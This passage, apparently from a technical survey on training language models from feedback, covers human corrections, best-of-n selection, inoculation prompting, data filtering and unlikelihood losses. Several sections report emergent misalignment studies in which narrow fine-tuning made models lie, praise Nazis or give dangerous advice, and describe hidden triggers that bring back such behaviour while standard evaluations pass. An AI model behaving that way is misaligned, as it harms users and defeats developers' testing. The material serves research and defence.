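In live conversations, crowdworkers judged 33.2% of the original chatbot's replies to be good. The figure was 39.4% after training on the human corrections alone and 41.9% with JUICER. Adding DIRECTOR, a model that also uses the bad replies and learns to avoid tokens typical of them, raised it to 45.5%. A chatbot trained with every judgement available reached 47.0%, so JUICER with DIRECTOR achieved most of the gain that the hidden labels could have given. Users' overall ratings improved only with DIRECTOR, which scored 3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for the original chatbot and 3.06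 for JUICER by itself.

The satisfaction model relies heavily on users' complaints. In this dataset, where every bad reply was followed by a complaint, giving the satisfaction model the user's next message raised its accuracy from about 75% to about 95% (chance is 50%). On real conversations with BlenderBot 3, where users could move on without complaining, accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 59.7%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that weaker labels could harm the later steps.

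Best-of-$n$ selection means generating many answers and keeping the best, as in step 3. If a model gives a good answer with probability $q$, at least one of $n$ independent samples is good with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. The refund assistant says "30" one time in five, so 16 samples would include a right answer 97% of the time, and nobody would have to write one for training. The method still depends on the selector picking the right answer. A selector that scored the old deadline higher would find a "60" among just four samples 99% of the time, and the shop would then train the assistant on the wrong deadline.

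### Collecting comments and edits together

Three years later, NVIDIA recruited over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries to build a much larger collection (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3*). Three to five annotators commented on each answer in 50 to 250 words, and the team kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most. Other annotators then edited the answer to follow the comments. The dataset has comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461. The team left out answers that most annotators found perfect, which had nothing to fix, or useless, which needed writing from scratch.

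Getting the editors to stick to the comments was difficult. Early on, many changed whatever they disliked, and they tended to shorten answers because deleting is easier than writing. The team had these edits redone and kept the bad versions as examples of what to avoid.

They trained one model to write comments and another to revise an answer in response to them. The editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear problems. This fault follows from the token-level loss. Human edits keep most of the original words, so a model that can see the original lowers its loss on most tokens by copying. Further training that rewarded good edits over bad or missing ones fixed the problem. A developer who trains only on the question and the finished edit doesn't face this particular shortcut, because the model has no faulty answer to copy.

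On Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, one round of comments and edits raised a strong 70-billion-weight model's score from 85.0 to 87.0. Plain best-of-16 selection reached 88.5 without comments. Eight drafts with many comments on each reached 91.0, with a roughly similar amount of generated text. It is less clear whether the comments themselves help. An editing model trained on the same edits scored 86.4 with the comments and 84.5 without them, but the margins of error overlap, and the model trained without comments did better on easier requests.

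Wang and colleagues also used the system's edited answers to about 21,850 prompts as training examples for fine-tuning. The model that wrote the first drafts improved from 85.0 to 88.4 on Arena Hard. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 62.4 to 88.8, though much of that gain may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from the edits.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

PALMS worked because 80 answers changed behaviour on questions they didn't cover, but the same tendency can do harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The user hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention that it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues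 called this emergent misalignment.

Neither of two control datasets produced the effect. One answered the same requests with secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Its answers were identical to the original ones, which suggests that the effect depends on what an answer implies about the assistant giving it.

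The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original figure of 20% came from eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training the open models on 5,400 of the 6,000 code examples and scoring how the models completed 240 unfinished sentences. For a sentence that began with a friend's betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, whereas the version trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the friend down with a gun.

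GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, both with over 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested, including Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights. The two results are consistent if larger models are more prone to the effect, as Schreiber and Goldstein argue, and they suggest that reassuring results on small models may not hold for larger ones. The damage also varies between questions put to the same model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers.

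*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) lists other narrow datasets that have the same effect: bad medical advice, risky financial advice, extreme sports, and number sequences written by a model with malicious instructions. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues produced the effect by training on odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Popular tastes did not produce it. Nothing suggests that correcting a refund deadline would corrupt an assistant. Training on the answers that LMSYS users praised for breaking safety rules would be riskier.

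Stopping training early may help prevent broad misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, models mostly learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, an earlier checkpoint kept at least 90% of the coding skill and showed no significant misalignment, though a small effect could have gone undetected. The other two runs had to stop at 75% and 87% of the skill to meet the same standard. Under adversarial prompts, the early version of one large model behaved much like the fully trained one.

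Adding good examples is the most natural remedy for harmful training data, but it can make a model look safer than it is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless chat. On standard questions, it gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. In another test, they trained a model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. Its answers were harmless when a user was bored on a road trip, but misaligned 8.7% of the time when he was bored on a fishing trip.

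Training on good chat after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate with the Python request fell to 0.41%, still about ten times its rate on standard questions. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have passed all of these models.

### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

Training on insecure code was harmless when the prompts asked for it, which suggests leaving the bad answers in the dataset and editing the prompts instead. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model.

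The gradient shows why this could work. Suppose the corrected refund assistant gives "60" a probability of 0.05, and an old help page slips into the training data. The gradient on the score of "60" is then −0.95, which pushes the model strongly back towards the wrong deadline. If the prompt says to use the old 60-day policy, the model might already give "60" a probability of 0.95. The gradient then shrinks to −0.05, and the example changes the model much less. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure for a general change.

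In a toy experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish." to the training prompts, the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code and the odd tastes. This sharply reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow task. A similarly worded placebo prompt, which said that the model writes code but didn't mention errors, had no such benefit.

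Choosing the instruction is hard. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that prompts work better when they bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly, but its own prompts often did not bring it out, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests.

The larger problem is that other prompts can still bring out the behaviour, as Tan and colleagues found. Dubiński and colleagues showed that even innocent prompts can do this. Their inoculated GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The original control, training on insecure code for teaching, also looks less free of misalignment now. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned class materials, although GPT-4o rarely did (0.3%).

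An instruction with the opposite meaning can also act as a trigger. After training on a dataset in which 90 answers matched Hitler's biography, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the dataset's answer format. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this rate to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. Using the same instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also made the Hitler answers return in many cases.

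Training a model on answers it wrote itself helps somewhat. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered any misalignment. Qwen3-32B did not show the same benefit.

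Later work has tried to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) introduces stratified inoculation, which mixes prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour into the training data. Some of these negate the inoculation prompt, and leaving out either of two kinds of negation increased leakage (unwanted behaviour under prompts that don't ask for it). *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares stratified inoculation with plain inoculation and with its own variant, which uses an invented word. Its results on a sports task show how large the drawbacks of plain inoculation can be. Each cell gives leakage on a scale from 0 to 1, then how much of the wanted behaviour the model retained.

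| Training method | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.89; 90% | 0.77; 95% | 0.43; 50% |
| Plain inoculation | 0.29; 19% | 0.19; 14% | 0.42; 26% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.14; 96% | 0.12; 77% | 0.24; 49% |
| Invented word | 0.12; 99% | 0.12; 89% | 0.22; 49% |

Plain inoculation reduced leakage in two of the models but destroyed most of the intended behaviour, and it did not help in OLMo. The newer methods look much better here, though the results in the last row come from the method's own inventors. Using an invented word does not always work either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used one at an earlier stage of training, and all the related cues it tested raised misalignment.

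Developers therefore need to look for triggers before release, but there are too many possible prompts to search blindly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to narrow the search. The prompts that bring back the most bad behaviour produce internal activations close to those of the inoculation prompt, and this closeness predicts a trigger's strength better than similar wording does.

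## Filtering, weighting and tagging training data

Inoculation prompting leaves bad answers in the dataset and changes the prompts around them. A developer who has a score for each piece of text can also remove the low-scoring text, give it less weight in training, or keep it and label it as bad. These methods don't require anyone to write a better answer, so they suit pretraining data, which contain too many documents to correct by hand.

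### Four ways to use a score

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares several objectives of this kind by training small models from scratch with each. The formulas below are slightly simplified from the paper and written as losses to minimise. $R(x)$ is the score of a text $x$, and higher is better.

Filtering gives a text full weight if its score is above a threshold $t$, and no weight otherwise:

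$$L_{\text{filter}}=-\sum_x w(x)\ln p_\theta(x),\qquad w(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }R(x)>t\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Reward-weighted regression keeps every text but multiplies its loss by a number that grows with the score:

$$L_{\text{RWR}}=-\sum_x e^{R(x)/\beta}\,\ln p_\theta(x)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much the score matters. Suppose the shop samples ten answers to the refund question from its assistant, and seven say "60", two say "30" and one says "90". A reviewer rates "30" as 1 and the rest as 0. With $\beta=0.5$, each good answer gets a weight of $e^2=7.39$ and each bad one a weight of 1, so the weighted share of "30" is

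$$\frac{2\times 7.39}{2\times 7.39+8\times 1}\approx 0.65$$

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the weighted shares, so training moves the probability of "30" from 0.20 towards 0.65. With $\beta=1$ the share would be only 0.40, and with $\beta=0.25$ it would be 0.93. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method turns into a filter that keeps only the best answers. The shop could also reach 0.93 in two rounds with $\beta=0.5$, by sampling and rating new answers after the first round.

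All the weights are positive, so training on a "60" still pushes the probability of "60" up. Its share falls only because training pushes "30" up harder. Unlikelihood training instead pushes the probability of unwanted text down directly. Unequal weights also make training depend on fewer examples. By a common measure, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, these ten answers count as about 4.4 equally weighted ones.

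Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts a predicted score, $V(x)$:

$$L_{\text{AWR}}=-\sum_x e^{(R(x)-V(x))/\beta}\,\ln p_\theta(x)$$

Korbak and colleagues add a layer to the language model that makes this prediction at every token. They train the layer alongside the model to reduce the squared error $(V-R)^2$. If the layer predicts the average rating of 0.2 for the refund answers, a good answer gets a weight of 4.95 and a bad one 0.67. The ratio between the two weights hasn't changed, so "30" again ends up with 0.65.

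Subtracting $V$ matters when there are several questions. Suppose the assistant also gives ten correct answers about opening hours, each rated 1. Reward weighting gives those answers a total weight of 74, compared with 23 for the refund answers, although the assistant has nothing left to learn about opening hours. If $V$ correctly predicts a score of 1, advantage weighting gives them a total weight of 10, compared with 15 for the refund answers.

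Conditional training keeps all the text at full weight and puts a tag before each segment, such as a sentence or a line of code:

$$L_{\text{cond}}=-\ln p_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\ldots,c^n,x^n)$$

Here $x^i$ is the $i$-th segment, and $c^i$ is a "good" tag if $R(x^i)\ge t$ and a "bad" tag otherwise. When people use the model, the program puts the good tag at the start of the model's text. The table shows the probabilities that would minimise each loss on the ten refund answers.

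| Method | Treatment of bad text | "60" | "30" | "90" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Learns it in full | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Filtering | Discards it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either weighted regression, $\beta=0.5$ | Shrinks its influence | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Conditional training, after the good tag | Learns it under a label | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Filtering and conditional training give the same result here, but they differ in what else the model learns. An old help page with the wrong deadline may also explain correctly how to pack a parcel. If the shop deletes the page, the assistant loses that explanation, whereas tagging each sentence puts a bad label only on the one about the deadline. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

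Training on tagged data also exposes the model to the old policy, so it might respond better to a customer who remembers the 60-day policy. But the model still contains the wrong answer, and anyone who can supply the bad tag can get it. Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness.

### From a few judgements to billions of tokens

Developers usually label a sample of text, train a classifier to predict the labels, and run it on the rest. For one of their tasks, Korbak and colleagues used an existing classifier of toxic comments to score each sentence in 1.95 million documents (3.32 billion tokens). The score was minus the probability that the sentence was toxic.

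Screening data can take much less computation than training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that first searches documents for suspicious words, then sends only those that contain them to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples. The pipeline used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model.

Errors are harder to keep small, especially when bad text is rare. Suppose 1% of a billion documents are bad, and a classifier flags 90% of the bad documents and 5% of the good ones. Removing every flagged document would discard 49.5 million good documents along with 9 million bad ones, and leave a million bad documents in the data.

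The damage from classifier errors depends on the method. If a classifier wrongly gives one of the seven "60" answers a score of 1, the probability of "30" falls from 1 to 0.67 under filtering and conditional training, and from 0.65 to 0.51 under reward weighting. If the classifier wrongly flags good text, filtering removes it, while a model trained with tags still learns from it under the wrong label.

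In recent work, language models have supplied many of the labels. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had GPT-4 label 10,000 examples for a classifier used to filter 600 billion tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also used models to label medical text, but they gave domain-level feedback by writing the definition of "medical" themselves. Their definition includes symptoms, treatments and virology but leaves out psychology, public health and pregnancy.

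### Removing documents or tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because most documents mix subjects. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used for training, only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Models can also learn a good deal from short passages. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

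Token-level filtering sets the weight of individual tokens to zero:

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In one version, loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In another, removal, the program also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

Rathi and Radford found the medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into many components. Claude models described the components and picked out the medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or weakly activated one and stood next to a medical token. Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they used its labels to train a smaller classifier.

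They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, trying to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, which models of this size can't learn well enough to test. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens removed less knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

To measure the effect, they estimated how much computation a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model. For the largest model trained with token removal, this was less than 1/7,000 of the computation the filtered model had used, which they call a slowdown of over 7,000 times. The slowdown from document filtering was about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

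The 7,000-fold figure is for predicting medical text, which the filter directly targets, so tests with questions are more convincing. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Models trained with token filtering also answered the public's health questions correctly at most a tenth as often, as graded by another model. For example, when asked how adults usually get botulism, one filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

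Token removal also makes the lost knowledge harder to restore, but by much less than the headline figure of 7,000 times suggests. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as one treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's representations of a subject after pretraining. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

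One experiment tested the effect of bad labels by randomly flipping some of the classifier's decisions. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A small increase in that rate made filtering much less effective, while further increases mattered less. Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate, because it removes nearly all the medical text along with some other text. Large enough models can then learn the other subjects from the remaining text, though more aggressive filters reduced performance on everything.

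Real classifiers don't make mistakes at random. One that always missed a particular disease would leave all the text about that disease in the data. Another of their experiments came closer to testing this problem by training a strong classifier on a weak one's labels. The strong classifier did better than the weak one at judging tokens but worse at judging documents.

Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, which would reverse the trend they found.

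### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested document filtering on larger models, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with questions about methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Their strongest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list compiled by a language model, without using a classifier. This removed about 8.4% of the main training data. A weaker version used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents, but only for the last 50 billion tokens.

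Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on another version, in which they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtering had no visible effect on unrelated knowledge. It also withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

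O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount for a determined attacker, though good text on dangerous subjects may be expensive to collect. A filtered model could also answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Safeguards added after pretraining helped against this, but no defense the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

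They also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology, hoping to make the dangerous facts harder to learn. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents may have taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

### Whether a model should see bad text

Unlike these results, experiments on toxic language suggest that training on unwanted material can help. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-weight models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abusive content. They then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0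 to 100, followed by the loss on ordinary web text.

| Training data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4; 2.60 | 36.3; 2.63 | 19.8; 2.88 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5; 2.62 | 16.3; 2.65 | 2.6; 3.23 |

Adding 4chan text made the model more toxic at first but much easier to correct. Weakly steering this model reduced toxicity more than strongly steering the clean model, and it reduced general ability far less. The benefit was smaller on a second set of prompts, where weak steering lowered toxicity to 24.8 for the clean model and 20.1 for the model trained with 4chan text. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made steering less effective.

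Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without disturbing much else. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan data. Two methods that label training text with its toxicity scored 22.0 and 19.0 on the test in the table, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. Weak steering of the model trained with 4chan data did better on both measures.

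Maini and colleagues combined filtering, rewriting and tagging in models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite text that scored 1 to 3 as educational material that explains the harm. They turned text that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into essays on why such requests are wrong.

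All the models also had ordinary safety training, and harmful requests almost never succeeded afterwards. Even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training, so the team then fine-tuned the models on maths problems and tried the requests again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Text with a score of 0 only | 43.8% |
| With rewrites added | 33.6% |
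| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With tags on harmful text as well | About 8% |

They insert a warning tag at random points in harmful text, making up 5% of its length. During generation, the program can compare several possible continuations and discard the half after which the model gives the tag the highest probability. Introducing the tag only in later fine-tuning left the success rate at about 30%.

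The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is evidence against filtering alone. The next three steps provide less evidence about whether a model needs to see bad text, because the rewrites, refusals and essays are safe. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from this project and found that the filtered ones didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* that a model trained without unsafe text can't learn to steer away from it when a user supplies some. They gave a model the openings of unsafe documents and used a second model to reward safe, coherent continuations. This raised its average safety score to 91.1, compared with 77.0 after ordinary training on filtered text and 75.5 after ordinary training on unfiltered text. Exposure to unsafe text alone therefore didn't help, because the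 model also had to learn what a good response looked like.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the two sides are studying different things. Knowing how to modify a virus requires precise facts from a small number of documents, and a filter can remove those documents. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no special facts, so a model can acquire it from text that looks harmless. This explanation fits the results so far. If it is right, developers should filter out dangerous knowledge but use examples, tags or later training to correct bad behaviour.

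A model without dangerous knowledge might still need to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the one trained on unfiltered data, and rarely refused other questions. The model trained with document filtering often refused both. They think token removal makes the task easy because the model can treat anything unfamiliar as medical. This wouldn't work for toxic text, which consists mostly of familiar words.

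Models trained with token filtering could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered models, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered both subjects out of the training data would therefore find it hard to train the model to treat them differently.

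## Unlikelihood training and other losses that push text down

The loss in supervised fine-tuning has a term for text the model should write but none for text it should avoid. Supervised fine-tuning therefore can't use feedback that only marks an output as wrong, such as a thumbs-down or a "60" struck out without a correction. To use such feedback directly, a developer can add a term to the loss that grows with the probability of the unwanted text.

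### A penalty on unwanted tokens

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a term of this kind. If $C_t$ is the set of unwanted tokens at position $t$, the loss at that position is

$$L_t=-\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\ln\bigl(1-p_\theta(c\mid y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual loss, the sum is the unlikelihood loss, and $\alpha$ sets how much the unlikelihood loss counts. If a reviewer has marked "60" as unwanted and the refund assistant gives it a probability of 0.70, the unlikelihood loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. With a probability of 0.05, the loss would be about 0.05.

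Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next word. In these continuations, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. In one, the model listed a few languages and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over.

Their token-level version trains on human-written text. $C_t$ contains every earlier word in the passage except the correct next one, so no labelling is needed. But this version never trains on the loops that the model generates. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a 100-word continuation, and the loss penalises each word that belongs to a repeated four-word sequence. The team ran only 1,500 updates in total, split equally between this loss and the one used earlier in training.

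The table shows the share of repeated four-word sequences for greedy search, which always picks the most likely next word, and for beam search, which keeps the ten most likely partial texts at each step. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token on human text, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeats, greedy search | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
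| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

Penalising the model's own text worked much better than penalising words in human text (the token-level penalty), and it didn't harm perplexity. Crowdworkers preferred continuations from the model trained with both penalties over the ordinary model's 82% of the time. They preferred continuations from the model trained with only the token-level penalty 57% of the time, which was not statistically significant.

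Yang's Stanford slides classify unlikelihood training as a loss update from domain-level feedback. That fits this experiment, because one rule about repetition covered every passage. The same loss can also use observation-level feedback, such as an employee's mark on a single "60".

### Contradictions in dialogue

A program can detect repetition by counting, but someone usually has to read the text to find a contradiction, as with the refund error. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) used pairs of sentences from conversations, labelled by whether the second followed from the first, was neutral or contradicted it. They applied the usual loss to sentences that followed or were neutral, and the unlikelihood loss to every token of the contradictions.

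Before this training, the chatbot gave contradictions a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral sentences 36.7, so it was more likely to write a contradiction. Contradictions are easy to predict because they often share most of their words with the earlier sentence. Given one sentence of each kind, the chatbot assigned the neutral one the higher probability only 18% of the time. After training, the perplexity of contradictions rose to 248.9, and the neutral sentence had the higher probability 78% of the time. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

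One of the paper's examples is very similar to the refund error. A speaker mentions having worked in real estate for 12 years. Before the training, a continuation that changed this to 15 years had a perplexity of 3.1, lower than the 3.9 of a correct paraphrase. After the training, the incorrect continuation had a perplexity of 17.6 and the paraphrase 3.8.

The improvement was smaller when the chatbot was given a whole conversation, with the perplexity of contradictions rising from 35.9 to 63.5. These tests also measured the probability the chatbot assigned to sentences written by people, not how often it contradicted itself in its own replies.

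Li and colleagues also used the loss to reduce a chatbot's overuse of common words, but a large $\alpha$ made the chatbot worse by other measures. The most common words made up 40% of human text and 49% of the chatbot's. With $\alpha=100$, their share fell to 43% and perplexity rose from 11.4 to 12.5. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, their share matched the human figure, but perplexity reached 14.4 and the replies overlapped less with human ones.

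### Where the probability goes

Probabilities have to add up to 1, so when training lowers one token, others must rise. The gradient shows which ones. If $c$ is the unwanted token, its probability changes with the scores as follows:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c}=p_c(1-p_c),\qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j}=-p_c\,p_j\quad(j\ne c)$$

The derivative of $-\ln(1-p_c)$ with respect to $p_c$ is $1/(1-p_c)$. Multiplying the two gives

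$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c}=p_c,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=-\frac{p_c\,p_j}{1-p_c}\quad(j\ne c)$$

The other tokens gain in proportion to their current probability. The table shows the result when a reviewer marks "60" as unwanted, and when she also gives "30" as the right answer (with $\alpha=1$). As before, each step has size 1 and acts directly on the scores.

| Token | Probability before | Gradient, "60" marked | Probability after | Gradient, "30" also given | Probability after |
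|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.44 | +1.40 | 0.17 |
| "30" | 0.20 | −0.47 | 0.40 | −1.27 | 0.71 |
| "90" | 0.10 | −0.23 | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.11 |

Marking "60" as wrong raises the score of the right answer, "30", but also raises that of the other wrong answer, "90". The score of "90" still rises when the right answer is supplied. Welleck and colleagues point out that with $\alpha=1$, this happens to every token other than the right answer and the unwanted one while the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5. Below 0.5, the likelihood term outweighs the penalty and pushes those other tokens down.

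If the shop marks only "60" and keeps taking small steps until the probability of "60" is 0.05, "90" rises to about 0.17 and then falls to 0.12, while "30" reaches 0.83. This good result depends on "30" having started out more likely than "90". If "90" had started at 0.20 and "30" at 0.10, the same training would have raised "90" to 0.83. The assistant would still be giving customers the wrong deadline, even though the reviewer's feedback was correct and the loss had fallen.

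Li and colleagues saw something similar in one experiment, where they penalised a chatbot for copying phrases from the text it was discussing. The share of copied phrases fell from 44% to 23%, but the share of phrases it repeated within a reply rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. On two other datasets, the same penalty reduced both copying and repetition.

The gradient also shows why it matters which tokens the reviewer marks. The push on an unwanted token equals its probability, so it is strongest for the tokens the model rated most likely. Suppose a customer gives "Refunds are available within 60 days" a thumbs-down, and the shop marks the whole sentence as unwanted. If "are" had a probability of 0.98 and "60" had 0.70, "are" is pushed down harder, although there was nothing wrong with it. Li and colleagues also penalised whole sentences, but they trained on good sentences at the same time, which would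 help to restore the probability of common words. The shop can avoid the problem by marking only the number.

### Contrasting a bad token with a likely alternative

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, compare the unwanted token with one alternative instead of all the others. They draw the alternative, $a$, from the model's $k$ most likely tokens, leaving out the unwanted one, and use the loss

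$$L=\ln\bigl(1+e^{\,z_c-z_a}\bigr)$$

The gradient is $p_c/(p_c+p_a)$ on the score of the unwanted token, the negative of that on the score of the alternative, and zero on all other scores. If the program draws "30" as the alternative to "60", the gradient is +0.78 for "60" and −0.78 for "30", and the score of "90" doesn't change.

With $k=2$, however, the program draws "90" one time in three and raises it instead. Averaged over the draws, the gradient on "90" is −0.29, which pushes it up slightly more than the unlikelihood loss does. The method therefore relies on the model's likely alternatives being good, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge.

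A chatbot with 400 million weights was fine-tuned on good and bad replies, and classifiers judged the replies it then generated. In the repeated version, a classifier labels the trained chatbot's replies, and the chatbot is trained again with these added to the training data.

| Training | Safe replies to toxic messages | Replies without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% |
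| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The 99.9% score is inflated because the classifier that scored the safety test had also labelled the replies for the extra training. But a separate toxicity checker gave similar results, and the single round, which lacked this advantage, still beat unlikelihood. A third task used people's verdicts on chatbot replies about many subjects. There the two methods scored almost the same for overlap with good human replies, at 17.8 and 17.5 points, up from 14.9 for the original chatbot.

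### Pushing on text that is already rare

Another way to push text down is gradient ascent, which raises the usual training loss instead of lowering it. This amounts to minimising $\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the model's probability for the unwanted token. The gradient on that token's score is $1-p_c$, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, and it never stops. Researchers have often used gradient ascent for unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data.

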